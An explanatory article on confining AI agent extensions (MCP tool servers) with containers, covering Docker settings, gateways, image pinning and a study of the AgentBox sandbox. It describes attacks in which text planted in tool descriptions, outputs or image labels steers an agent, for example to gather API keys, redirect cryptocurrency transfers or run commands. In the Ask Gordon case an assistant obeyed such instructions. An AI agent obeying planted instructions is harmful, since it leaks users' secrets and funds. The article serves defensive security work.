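# Containers and sandboxes as defences against compromised AI agent extensions

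## What is an agent extension, and what can it reach when nothing confines it?

A sandbox is an enforced limit on which files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. A container is a common way to build one, by giving a group of programs a restricted view of the computer they run on. Both are older than AI agents and are now used to protect people from the third-party code they add to their agents.

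An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that read files or search the web. Users give an agent new abilities by adding extensions, which are third-party code or instructions. The main kind is the tool server, a separate program that offers tools to the agent over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) considers MCP the de facto standard for this purpose. Developers download its official software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' July release post, Model Context Protocol (2026).

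Almost anyone can publish a tool server. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, counted over 16,000 public servers by August 2025, most from community developers, on platforms with no settled vetting process. Some extensions are malicious, either because their author made them that way or because an attacker later took them over. The damage a compromised extension can do depends on what it can reach, and by default a tool server on the user's own machine can reach nearly everything the user can.

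### From the user's words to a tool's result

MCP divides the work among three roles. The host application, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code, runs the agent. It creates a client for each tool server it connects to, a small component that exchanges messages with that server. The tool server carries out the requested work.

The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* includes a weather tool. A request passes through the system like this:

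1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a name, a free-text description and a schema of the expected inputs for each tool it offers.
2. The host application merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model, along with the user's question about the weather in San Francisco.
3. The model picks `weather_current` and fills in the inputs: San Francisco, imperial units.
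4. The client sends these to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a line of text (68°F, partly cloudy).
5. The host application adds that text to the conversation. The model reads it, and either answers the user or asks for another tool.

Steps 3 to 5 form the agent loop, which repeats many times in a longer task. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes documentation for a codebase with two tool servers, one for files and one for fetching web pages. The model requests source files, then web pages about a library the code uses, then a write to a README file. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, or when the agent stops it after a timeout or too many calls.

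(Papers from before July 2026 describe an opening handshake and a lasting session between client and server. That month's release removed both from the protocol, but the order of listing, calling and returning a result is unchanged.)

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host application enforces this by choosing what to send to each server. But this isolation applies only to messages and does not limit what a tool server does as an ordinary program on the user's computer.

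### What happens when a local server starts

A local server runs on the user's machine. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic recommends local servers for tools that need a browser, the user's files or a database connection. The user adds one by putting an entry in the host application's configuration file. The entry holds a command, its arguments, and sometimes a working directory and environment variables, which are named values that a program receives at start-up. These values often include passwords or keys.

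The host application then runs the command as a child process. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the two exchange messages, one per line, over standard input and standard output, the text streams that every process has. If the server exits unexpectedly, the client should restart it. Many entries use the commands `npx` or `uvx`, which download a package and run it in one step. Most host applications also start every configured server each time they open, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so a user who pastes in a malicious entry once will run the attacker's code at each launch.

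An operating system decides what a process may do mainly by which user it belongs to, and a child process normally belongs to the same user as its parent. A weather server started this way therefore needs no software flaw or stolen password to open the user's documents, source code and SSH keys (the files that log the user in to other machines), connect to any address the user's network permits, or launch other programs.

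Environment variables are a partial exception. The official Python kit, documented in Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, passes a server only a short default list plus whatever the configuration entry adds. The TypeScript kit, in Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, also limits what a server inherits by default. According to the copy of its code in Glama's *Codebase MCP*, the default list on Mac and Linux is HOME, LOGNAME, PATH, SHELL, TERM and USER. So a cloud key that exists only as a variable in the host application's environment does not reach the server automatically.

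But host applications can override that default. In September 2025 a developer, fbricon (2025), proposed that the coding agent Continue pass its entire environment to tool servers, because `npx` failed to start without it. Even with the short list, the server can read many of the same secrets from files under the user's home folder.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. This safeguard covers the request but not the code behind it. Suppose the user approves a call to `get_weather` with the input "New York". If the server's code also copies an SSH key while it looks up the temperature, the theft may not appear in any message between client and server. The code can also act before any tool call, because it starts running when the server process starts.

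An attacker can even put malicious instructions in the command that launches an extension. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* includes an example that runs a package with `npx` and then sends the user's private SSH key to an outside website.

### Remote servers, plugins and skills

A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the client reaches it over the web. The user's computer never executes the server's code, so the server cannot directly open the user's files. The client sends it the inputs to each call and often an access token for an account. For a server that manages email, that may be enough to do serious harm, and a sandbox on the user's machine cannot restrict what the server does with the data and access it receives.

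This separation also depends on secure client software. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a package that connects clients to remote servers. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer.

Some agents also accept plugins that run inside the agent's own process. Such a plugin shares the agent's memory, including the conversation and any keys the agent holds. Because they share a process, confining the plugin from outside means confining the whole agent. Skills are written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that the agent loads when a task needs them. The instructions go straight to the model, and the scripts run with whatever access the agent gives them.

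### Code that acts on the machine, text that acts on the model

A compromised extension can do harm in two ways. Its code can read files, open connections or start programs on the machine, as any malware would. Its text can also lead the model to do harm with tools the user has authorised it to use.

A malicious server can attack through text because the model reads much of what the server supplies. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by malicious servers into twelve categories, and for tools they separate the description, the internal logic and the output. Only the logic is code in the ordinary sense. The model reads the description before it chooses a tool and the output afterwards. Shen and colleagues call all such text fields the "semantic attack surface". It includes the notes on individual inputs in a tool's schema, which few people would think to inspect. A language model cannot reliably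 distinguish the user's instructions from instructions planted in this text.

Five attack types recur in the research. Most of the examples below come from Bühler and colleagues, who call the cross-server type a "puppet attack". The calendar example comes from a post on the protocol's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Attack type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-level attack | The extension's code does the harm, without needing to influence the model | A "Google Maps" server assembles the address 35.34.36.78 from character codes and contacts it in place of Google |
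| Prompt injection | Text placed where the model will read it makes the model act for an attacker | The description of a calendar event leads an agent to misuse its code-execution tool |
| Tool poisoning | The attacker hides a prompt injection in a tool's description | The description of `get_company_data` directs the agent to confidential files |
| Rug pull (change after approval) | An extension behaves well until the user trusts it, then changes | After its third call, `get_weather_forecast` acquires a description that tells the agent to collect API keys |
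| Cross-server attack | One server's text steers the model into misusing another server's tools | A poisoned description changes the address that an honest web-fetching server visits |

These types overlap. Tool poisoning is a special case of prompt injection, and a cross-server attack usually begins with a poisoned description. A rug pull is distinguished by its timing, so it can involve either a tool's description or its code. Bühler and colleagues define it as a change to the description. Zhao and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the code, in which an automatic-update flag in the configuration entry makes the host application fetch the author's latest release.

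The July 2026 specification lets a server's list of tools change over time, but not as a side effect of other requests. The weather example arguably breaks that rule. A dishonest server can ignore the rule, and the NSA guide warns that a server the user already trusts can often change its capabilities or data access without new approval. The guide cites a demonstration that combined several of these types. A malicious server's descriptions made an agent leak messages through an honest WhatsApp server, and the hostile text appeared only after the malicious server's second use.

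### Who the attacker is

In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker writes a tool server, controls all of its code and documentation, and publishes it where people look for tool servers. They assume that the user installs the server in good faith, the host application works as its developers intended, and the model has no hidden backdoor. The attacker wants to compromise the machine, manipulate the model or deceive the user.

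Bühler and colleagues make similar assumptions but study a narrower set of attacks. They count an attack only if it leads a server to access files, the network or other system resources, since access control can block those actions. They exclude attacks that only corrupt the model's answer. This is reasonable for building a sandbox, but a sandbox that succeeds against their set of attacks remains untested against some attacks that use the text route.

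A defence that starts each local server inside a sandbox depends on a trustworthy host application, because the host application launches those servers. The attacker does not always need to control an extension. In the calendar example, the attacker only needs to get an event into the user's calendar, even if the calendar server is working as intended.

### Blast radius and least privilege

The blast radius of a component is the most damage it could do if an attacker controlled it. For an unconfined local server, that covers the user's files, the accounts whose keys are on the machine, and whatever else the machine can reach over the network. The server's purpose makes little difference, so a calculator and a database manager have much the same blast radius if both run as ordinary child processes.

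Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. A weather server, for example, needs to contact one weather service but doesn't need the user's home folder. The Model Context Protocol security guide advises host applications to launch local servers in a sandbox with minimal default rights, and to let users grant more, such as access to a particular folder, when a server needs it. The guide also applies the rule to access tokens. A server should start with a token for basic read operations and request more permissions only when a task requires them, because a stolen token with broad permissions such as `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*` gives a thief much more access.

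Expected damage is roughly the chance of a compromise multiplied by the damage if it happens. Vetting, code scanners and careful users can lower the chance. A sandbox can limit the damage, but it leaves the chance about the same because it does not make an author more honest or a package harder to hijack.

Zhao and colleagues found that they could generate large numbers of malicious servers at almost no cost, and the scanners they tested did not detect them adequately. Developers also cannot rely on a server's own labels. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only, but its maintainers acknowledge in a post on the Model Context Protocol blog that a dishonest server can apply that mark to a tool that deletes files. To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, they point developers to network controls or sandboxing.

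Even a perfectly enforced limit leaves the attacker with whatever access the task requires. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control in general cannot prevent misuse within the permissions a policy grants. For example, a file server allowed to write to one project folder can still destroy the files in it.

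## How does a container confine a tool server?

A container takes away most of the access that a local server would otherwise inherit from the user. These limits are enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every program's requests for files, network and memory. Docker, the best-known container software, creates a container by applying several separate Linux kernel features to an otherwise ordinary process. (On Mac and Windows it does this inside a Linux virtual machine.) Each feature stops different attacks, and a user can weaken or switch off most of the features individually, so the protection a container gives depends heavily on its settings.

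### What the server can see

Namespaces give a group of processes its own version of some part of the system. The mount namespace gives the server a file tree that comes from an image, a packaged copy of the program and everything it needs to run. A malicious server can't open the user's SSH key because that file isn't in the tree. Oliveira and Fiser (2025), in *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure*, asked a containerised server that controls a web browser to open `/etc/passwd`, which lists a Linux machine's accounts, and got the container's copy instead of the host's. The same separation hides the host application's configuration file, which may contain the keys for every other server.

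A mount makes a chosen host folder visible inside the container. A containerised server can't access any host files unless somebody adds a mount, according to Docker's *How to build and deliver an MCP server for production*. If the mount is read-only, the server can read the folder but can't encrypt, alter or delete anything in it.

A container's process namespace lets a tool server see only the processes in its own container. Without this limit, a server could often get secrets, such as a cloud key, that MCP's software kits withhold by passing it only a short list of environment variables. This is because a Linux process can normally read the start-up environment of another process run by the same user, through a file under `/proc`.

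The network namespace gives the container its own network connections and its own `localhost`, the address by which a machine reaches itself. Docker's default mode, `bridge`, puts the container on a private virtual network with a route to the internet. Where Docker runs directly on Linux, a malicious server in this mode can't reach a database that listens only on the host's `localhost`. On Docker Desktop, the usual version on Mac and Windows, the server can reach such services through the special name `host.docker.internal`. On any of these systems, it can still send stolen data to any outside address. The mode `none` blocks all of these connections.

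Other namespaces cover smaller things, such as the machine's name and the memory that programs share. Docker's open-source engine recently added one for clocks. Containers now get a private time namespace by default on kernels that support it, according to release notes from the container company Mirantis.

By default, Docker does not separate user numbers, so the root user (the administrator) inside a container has the same user number as root on the Linux host, although with fewer powers. A user namespace can map the container's root to an ordinary user on the host. The German trade article *Docker Podman Security* explains that Docker's rootless mode works this way, so a process that breaks out has no root rights on the host. The article also lists flaws that rootless mode did not stop.

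### What the server can use, and what it can ask for

Control groups limit how much processor time, memory and other resources a set of processes can use. They stop a server from filling the machine's memory or launching copies of itself until nothing else can run. They do little against theft, since copying a key takes almost no memory. A server limited to one processor can also still mine cryptocurrency on it.

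Linux divides root's authority into about forty separate powers, called capabilities. By default, Docker leaves a container's root user with 14 of them, though most tool servers need none. One of the 14 lets a process ignore file permissions, so a malicious server running as root could read private files in a mounted folder that an ordinary user could not. Another lets a process forge network packets, which the server could use to impersonate a neighbouring container.

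A system-call filter limits which system calls, or requests to the kernel, a process can make. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and Docker's default filter blocks several dozen, including those that load code into the kernel or replace the running kernel. The filter also leaves an attacker less kernel code in which to look for a flaw. All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a serious flaw in it can defeat every measure described here. This is the main argument for using small virtual machines.

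A container starts with the environment variables stored in its image and those that the user names with the `-e` option. Docker doesn't copy the rest of the user's environment.

### One server, wrapped

Suppose Ana wants her agent to search a folder of project documents. The usual entry in the host application's configuration file looks like this:

```json
"docs": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "@example/docs-server", "/home/ana/project/docs"]
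}
```

The server can read that folder, and everything else Ana can read. This is the same server in a tightly limited container:

```json
"docs": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": [
    "run", "-i", "--rm",
    "--read-only",
    "--tmpfs", "/tmp:size=64m",
    "--user", "10001:10001",
    "--cap-drop", "ALL",
    "--security-opt", "no-new-privileges",
    "--memory", "512m",
    "--cpus", "1",
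    "--pids-limit", "100",
    "--mount", "type=bind,src=/home/ana/project/docs,dst=/docs,readonly",
    "--network", "none",
    "example/docs-server@sha256:DIGEST",
    "/docs"
  ]
}
```

| Option | Effect on this server |
|---|---|
| `-i` | Keeps standard input open, so that MCP messages can reach the server |
| `--rm` | Deletes the container when the server exits, with anything the server wrote in it |
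| `--read-only` | Stops the server from changing its own program files or installing software in the container |
| `--tmpfs` | Provides 64 MB of scratch space, held in memory and lost on exit |
| `--user` | Runs the server under a number that belongs to no account on Ana's machine, instead of as root |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes every capability |
| `no-new-privileges` | Prevents the server from gaining powers by launching a program such as `sudo` |
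| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | Cap memory, processor time, and the number of processes and threads |
| `--mount` | Shows the server one folder, under the name `/docs`, which it cannot change |
| `--network none` | Cuts the server off from other machines and from services on Ana's own |
| `@sha256:DIGEST` | Identifies one exact image (a real entry has 64 characters in place of `DIGEST`) |

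The system-call filter needs no option, because Docker applies its default filter unless the user turns it off.

MCP still works because its messages travel through standard input and output, not over a network. The host application starts the `docker` command as its child process, just as it started `npx` before. That command has Docker's background service create the container, then copies bytes in both directions between the host application and the server. Without `-i`, the server's input would be closed, and the server would normally exit at once. The `t` in `-it`, which many Docker tutorials use, adds a simulated terminal that can alter the text and corrupt the messages.

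The pipe is also the server's only remaining way to send data out of the container. A malicious version of Ana's server could still read every document in the folder and return any text to the model.

The second entry no longer uses `npx` because downloading the package at launch needs a network connection and somewhere to write. Somebody must instead install the package when building the image. Any malicious installation script then runs during the build, where it normally has network access but can't see Ana's home folder.

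The order of the arguments matters too. Docker reads the options before the image's name and passes everything after it to the server. Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* (2025) compares the same server with and without a container, and its container example ends with `--user me`. In that position the words are an argument to the server and don't change which user it runs as. A protective option placed there would fail the same way, without an error from Docker. The example also sets an API key in the entry's `env` block but has no `-e` option, so the `docker` command would receive the key but not pass it to the server.

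Ana's server is easy to confine because it needs no network. A weather server needs one, and `bridge` would let it contact any host. A stricter design puts the server on an internal Docker network, which has no route to the internet, with a proxy that forwards requests only to approved domains.

### Gateways

Few users will write a dozen options for every server, so a gateway program does it for them. It starts many containerised servers and passes messages between them and the agent. The host application then needs only one configuration entry.

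When Docker's gateway receives a request, it identifies which server offers the tool and starts that server's container if it isn't already running. It then injects any credentials, applies restrictions, forwards the request and returns the result, as Docker's *MCP Gateway* describes. The gateway can also limit which tools the agent sees. One configuration in Docker's launch post of July 2025 exposes only four named tools from two servers, one for Brave search and one for Wikipedia.

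The defaults are looser than Ana's configuration. The gateway gives each server one processor and 2 GB of memory, according to Docker's reference page. It also logs calls and scans messages, blocking any that appear to contain secrets. The page lists no default for `--block-network` or `--verify-signatures`, which normally means that such switches are off. Servers cannot access host files unless the user grants a mount, according to Docker's page on the MCP Toolkit, the gateway's desktop interface.

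Collabnix's *Running MCP Gateway in a Docker container* includes a July 2025 log of the options the gateway used to start one server. They included `no-new-privileges`, the processor and memory limits, and the `bridge` network, but not `--read-only`, `--cap-drop`, `--user` or a limit on processes. A server started that way could contact any address on the internet, and it kept Docker's default 14 capabilities if its image ran as root. Later versions of the gateway may use different options.

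MCPProxy, an independent gateway, automatically wraps existing `npx` and `uvx` entries in containers. It chooses a general-purpose image based on the command, such as `node:20` for `npx`. Isolation is off by default, according to MCPProxy's *Docker Security Isolation*. Once the user turns it on, each server gets 512 MB of memory, one processor and the `bridge` network. Dropping capabilities requires an extra argument.

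This is much less work than building an image for each server, but the package still downloads at every fresh start. The container therefore needs a network connection and a writable disk, and the user has no fixed copy of the code. MCPProxy leaves alone any entry that already begins with `docker`. This avoids running Docker inside Docker, but a badly written `docker run` entry gets none of MCPProxy's limits.

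Docker states that a secret from its own store goes only to the server's container and does not appear when someone inspects that container. MCPProxy passes secrets as environment variables, and its documentation warns that inspecting the container reveals them. With either product, a malicious server can still read the secrets passed to it.

A gateway is also a new target. Three flaws in or around Docker's gateway show different ways for its protection to fail:

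- **Launch settings from an untrusted source.** Images carry labels, short notes that describe their contents. Docker's gateway treated one label as a source of launch settings, including which host folders to mount. An attacker could run code as root on the host if a user referred to a malicious image, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection* (2026). The container had this access from the moment it started, so `no-new-privileges` gave no protection, as Miggo's *CVE-2026-55887* explains. OSV's *GO-2026-5604* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.21.0 up to the fix in 0.42.2.
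- **A gateway that listens on the network.** Before version 0.28.0, a malicious website could manipulate a user's tools if the gateway was running in one of its network modes. The default mode, which uses standard input and output, was safe, according to GCVE's *GHSA-46gc-mwh4-cc5r* (2025).
- **A valid request with a bad origin.** Researchers at the security company Noma put instructions in an image's label and asked Docker's AI assistant, Ask Gordon, about the image. The assistant followed the instructions and sent a tool request, which the gateway carried out. The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Ask Gordon AI Flaw Allowing Code Execution* (2026) reports that Docker fixed this in November 2025.

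The Ask Gordon flaw is the hardest to prevent by design, because the gateway received a well-formed request from a trusted client, and nothing in the request showed that an attacker had written it. The flaw is also more dangerous because the gateway starts containers, so it must be able to control Docker, which is enough to take over the host.

### Pinning and signing the image

A container limits what a server's code can do but doesn't determine which code runs. Most people refer to an image by a tag, such as `docs-server:latest`, and whoever controls the repository can point a tag at a different image at any time. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the image, so any change to the image produces a different digest. If Ana's entry names a digest, Docker will run only that exact image.

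Pinning therefore stops a rug pull that replaces the code, because the pinned copy stays the same. In September 2025 an unofficial server for the email service Postmark, with 1,500 downloads a week, began copying every message to an attacker. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) note in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that users who always ran the latest version received the change without noticing.

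Pinning also helps when an attacker gets into a publisher's account. SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse* reports that a flaw in Docker Hub, the largest public image library, could have let outsiders replace images in other people's repositories. Docker fixed the flaw within four hours of being told about it on September 30, 2026, and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. A replacement image would have reached users who followed a tag but not those who had pinned a digest.

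A server pinned to one image receives no security fixes until someone changes the pin. The pin covers only what is in the image, so a server with network access can still download new code after it starts and run it in memory. Pinning also doesn't protect a user whose first copy is already malicious.

A signature shows who published an image. Docker says it builds and signs the images in the `mcp/` section of its catalog and attaches a list of their components. In a post on securing the catalog, Docker says it also ties entries to a specific commit (a recorded version) of the source code and writes that commit into the image's labels, so users can trace an image back to its code. In July 2026, Mirantis deprecated Docker Content Trust, an older signing system, in favour of a newer one, Cosign.

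A malicious program can still carry a valid signature. Docker builds the code for third-party servers in the catalog and checks that each server starts and can list its tools. These checks would not expose a server that steals data on its third call. Docker's *MCP Toolkit FAQs* describes the company's checks as "not yet exhaustive".

### Settings that undo the protection

The most damaging mistake is to mount Docker's control socket, the file through which programs send commands to Docker's background service, in the server's container. A server that can use the socket can start a second container with the host's whole disk mounted and no restrictions, so the limits on its own container make no difference. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because it protects the file but still lets the server send commands through it.

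A flaw in Docker Desktop let any container reach Docker's control interface over an internal network address, even with no socket mounted. On Windows, an attacker could use this access to read the entire disk and become administrator. On a Mac, the attacker could control every container, but Docker Desktop still asked the user before mounting a personal folder. Linux was unaffected, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes CVE-2025-9074, Critical Container Escape Vulnerability With CVSS Score 9.3* (2025).

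Mounting the whole home folder is an easy mistake to make, since it saves deciding which subfolder a server needs. It gives the server access to the SSH keys, cloud credentials and host application's settings that the container would otherwise hide. If the mount is writable, a compromised server can add a command to a file that the user's terminal runs at start-up. The command then runs outside the container the next time the user opens a terminal, so the attack requires no flaw in Docker or the kernel.

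Sharing the host's network (`--network host`) removes the network namespace. On Linux, the server can then reach every service on the host's `localhost`, and many of those services require no password because their developers assumed that only local programs could connect. The `--privileged` option is worse because it restores all capabilities, turns off the system-call filter and exposes the host's devices.

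Passing in the whole environment takes more effort, because Docker copies only the variables the user specifies. People usually pass in everything by pointing `--env-file` at a project's `.env` file, which may hold keys for a dozen services when the server needs only one. If a host application gives its entire environment to each child process, as one developer proposed for Continue, the `docker` command receives those variables but doesn't automatically pass them to the server inside the container.

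Running as root is the most common weakness anyone has counted. Oliveira and Fiser examined 22,000 repositories of MCP servers and found that 5,414 included a Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image. Only 1,276 of these set a low-privilege user, and 96 explicitly chose root. The other 4,042 used their base image's default user, which is usually root. The person running the container can correct this with `--user`, as in Ana's entry, unless the server needs root.

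A configuration entry that begins with `docker run` can be less safe than it looks. If a stranger's instructions include an option such as `-v /:/host`, the container starts with access to the host's whole filesystem.

### How far the published advice agrees

Errico and colleagues, who work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, take the firmest position, that every tool server must run in a container or virtual machine. Docker's *MCP Security* (2025) also tells developers to containerise every server and treat each one as untrusted code. Docker sells container software, but its reasoning doesn't depend on its own products. Model Context Protocol advises but does not require sandboxing for local servers, and the NSA names sandboxing as one of several standard ways to put its recommendations into practice.

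The three sources with detailed settings overlap only in part:

| Measure | Errico and colleagues | Oliveira and Fiser | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only files | By default, with named writable folders | Yes, with small scratch space if needed | Where possible |
| Network | Approved addresses only | Block everything, then allow a few addresses | Restrict outgoing traffic at the gateway |
| Processor and memory limits | Yes, and disk space | Not listed | Yes |
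| Dropped capabilities, non-root user | Not in the container rule | Yes | Not listed |
| Secrets | No inherited credentials or variables | Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions | Managed store, short-lived tokens |
| Image | Vetted private registry, fixed versions | Signed by the vendor | Signed, pinned by digest |

None of the three lists covers everything in Ana's entry. They agree most closely on restricting the network, yet both gateways leave outgoing traffic open by default. This is probably for convenience, because blocking the network breaks any server that calls an outside service until someone works out which addresses it needs.

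In its May 2025 post, Docker suggested that servers could supply some of this information themselves, with a tool marked as read-only getting a read-only mount. A server would gain nothing by falsely marking a tool as read-only, since the label would only reduce its access. The scheme becomes unsafe if servers can also use their own labels to request more access.

A rule that every server must run in a container is hardest to apply to servers that act on the user's machine, such as one that edits files across many projects or controls the user's own browser. These servers can run in containers, but only with mounts and connections that restore much of the access the container would otherwise block. Errico and colleagues propose that organisations run trusted servers locally and untrusted ones in containers on managed machines elsewhere. This doesn't work well for an untrusted server that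 needs the user's own files.

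## Does a container stop malicious tool servers when tested?

A tightly configured container stops a malicious tool server from opening files or contacting addresses that the user never approved, but it doesn't stop harm that needs only approved access. The most direct evidence comes from AgentBound, a system that Bühler and colleagues built to pair each tool server with a list of permissions and a container that enforces the list. They tested it on their own SSH-key stealer and on 14 servers from public collections, some malicious and some deliberately vulnerable. They report that it stops eight of the 14, partly stops one and fails against five.

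### A permission list modelled on Android's

An Android app comes with a manifest, a file that declares which parts of the phone the app may use. Bühler and colleagues designed an equivalent for tool servers. To decide which permissions it should cover, they collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched each use to the Android permissions it would need. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, such as access to body sensors, and added some that desktop programs need, such as running commands. The final list has 18 capabilities, including `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` for reading files and `mcp.ac.network.client` for outgoing connections.

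A capability is general, so the user has to make it specific before the server starts. For file access, the user picks a folder and chooses read-only or read-write. For network access, the user gives an exact web address. With the agent that writes documentation for a codebase, the user would let the file server read the source code and write the README file, and would let the web-fetching server contact only the library's documentation site. A developer whose server always calls the same service can put that address in the manifest in advance, but folders that change from run to run need fresh consent each time. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound aborts the launch.

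AgentBox, the half of the system that enforces permissions, is a Docker container that starts with no access. It mounts each approved folder, sets each approved environment variable, and adds a firewall rule for each approved web address. The firewall blocks all other traffic. The server's own code needs no changes. AgentBox offers detailed control over only these three kinds of access. It can only allow or block a camera or microphone entirely, and finer control over devices, location or the clipboard would need a separate trusted program on the host.

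The server's developer normally writes the manifest, and the developer may be the attacker. A malicious weather server's manifest can simply declare that the server reads files. The user can see that request, but is protected only if they question why a weather server needs access to a folder, and refuse.

### What popular servers need

Strict defaults are practical only if benign servers can work under them. Bühler and colleagues selected the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in PulseMCP, a public directory, and could download 296. For each server, a language model drafted five manifests from the code and documentation, and a second model merged them into one.

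| Capability | Share of 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network connections | 83.1% |
| Reading environment variables | 79.6% |
| Reading files | 74.1% |
| Writing files | 49.3% |

Cutting off the network, which suited Ana's document server, would therefore break about five in six popular servers. Read-only mounts are a much less disruptive default, since half the servers never need to write.

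The first and third rows add up to 157%, so at least 57% of the servers must need both network and file access. A malicious server needs the same access to steal files. For most of the popular servers, then, a user can't stay safe by blocking either one entirely, and has to rely on limiting the server to a narrow folder and a short list of addresses.

These percentages are estimates from reading code, and nobody checked them against the servers' behaviour. They also depend on the list of permissions used. When the same generator used Android's full permission list, the share of servers that needed to read files fell to 50.3%, while the share that needed the internet rose to 90.5%. Some of the file reading may also be harmless, because a server that reads only its own settings file can do so inside its container without a mount.

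### Can a model write the manifest?

Bühler and colleagues report 80.9% accuracy for the generated manifests. They posted manifests on the GitHub pages of 96 popular servers and asked the maintainers to check them. About 71 never answered. Of the rest, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. Many of the acceptances were a few words long ("It's accurate, thanks"). The 80.9% is 17 out of the 21 who reached a verdict. With so few answers, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 92%, and even that assumes the maintainers who replied were typical.

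Two members of the team also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each. The generator agreed with them on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, which they report as 96.5%. This figure isn't comparable with the 80.9% from the maintainers, who judged whole manifests. It counts individual decisions, and most of those are an easy "no" because most servers need only a few capabilities. The generator's whole manifest matched the handwritten one for 28 of the 48 servers, or 58%.

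For security, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the generator left out. An omission makes a benign server fail until somebody adds the permission, which is inconvenient but safe. In the other six, the generator added a capability that the server doesn't need, which would give an attacker extra access.

The maintainers complained about unnecessary permissions. One pointed out that a server with permission to read files only called web services. No maintainer mentioned a missing capability, although the handwritten manifests had revealed many, which suggests that some of the reviews were quick.

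### Attack by attack

The team's own malicious server tried to steal the user's private SSH key. They ran it under three settings:

- **A.1, no sandbox.** The server read the key and sent it out.
- **A.2, network blocked.** The server read the key but couldn't send it over the network.
- **A.3, full sandbox.** The server couldn't open the key file at all.

A.3 is a better result than it may seem next to A.2, because in A.2 the thief still held the key and could have passed it to the model as a tool result.

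The next four servers (B.1 to B.4) come from a public dataset of MCP attacks. The other ten (C.1 to C.10) come from Damn Vulnerable MCP Server, a training project. LangDB lists the project's challenges by number and name.

| Server | What goes wrong | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.1 Google Maps | Contacts an attacker's address in place of Google's | Yes | The address isn't approved |
| B.2 Time | Its description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool | No | The transfer uses a permitted service |
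| B.3 Weather | Swaps the address of its weather service while running | Yes | The new address isn't approved |
| B.4 WeChat | Accepts crafted input that alters its database commands | No | The server needs its database |
| C.1 Basic prompt injection | Text manipulates the model | No | The attack targets the model, not the server |
| C.2 Tool poisoning | A tool description sends the agent to confidential files | Yes | The files are out of reach |
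| C.3 Excessive permission scope | A tool has more access than it should | Yes | The container removes the excess |
| C.4 Rug pull | A description changes after the third call and asks for keys | Yes | The files with the keys are out of reach |
| C.5 Tool shadowing | A malicious tool overrides a legitimate one | Yes | The attack needs system resources |
| C.6 Indirect prompt injection | Instructions arrive inside data | No | The attack targets the model, not the server |
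| C.7 Token theft | The server stores access tokens carelessly | No | The flaw involves no system resource |
| C.8 Malicious code execution | A vulnerable tool runs an attacker's code | Yes | File and shell access are limited |
| C.9 Remote access control | An attacker gains access to the system | Yes | File and shell access are limited |
| C.10 Multi-vector | Combines several of the above | In part | Depends on the method |

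The classification of C.3 is doubtful. Bühler and colleagues use it in their threat model as an example of an attack that access control can't address, because it only changes a tool's output, but they count it as preventable in their results. The project's README, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *damn vulnerable MCP server*, describes a tool with overly permissive access, which fits better with counting it as preventable.

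Nearly all the results in the table follow one rule. The container stops an attack if the attack needs the server to use any file, address or program that the user has not granted it. The container does not have to recognise the attack. The Google Maps server fails in the same way as an honest server with a typing error in its web address. The time server's attack needs no permissions from that server, because it only supplies text and another server makes the transfer. Restricting the time server's permissions further would therefore not have stopped the attack.

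The rule also explains why a result from one container doesn't carry over to another. The server built to steal SSH keys ran the same code all three times, and only *P* changed. The Google Maps attack failed because AgentBox allowed connections only to approved addresses. On Docker's `bridge` network, which the gateways from Docker and MCPProxy use by default, the server would have reached the attacker.

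In C.2 and C.4, the hostile text still reaches the model, which may well follow it and request the secret file. The theft fails because the server can't open that file, but this defence works only if no other tool can open it. AgentBox confines tool servers, so a model that followed the hostile text could still use a file-reading tool built into the host application.

The test covered only fifteen servers, and its conditions favoured the defence. The testers wrote the manifest for their own malicious server by hand, and wrote those for the ten challenge servers during testing, when they could already see what each attack needed. Only the four B servers had manifests generated from their harmless versions, which is closer to what a real user would have, and AgentBox stopped two of them. The public servers also predate AgentBox, so none was designed to get around it. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge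 that an attacker with a working exploit for Docker or the Linux kernel could bypass AgentBox.

### Weak points in the enforcement

AgentBox starts the container, installs the server's package from a public registry, and then closes the network. Docker attaches mounts when it creates a container, so a malicious installation script would have access to the user's approved folders while the network was still open. The data-stealing server in A.2 failed only because it did not act until the network was closed. Installing the package in a separate container with no mounts, or building an image in advance, would fix this.

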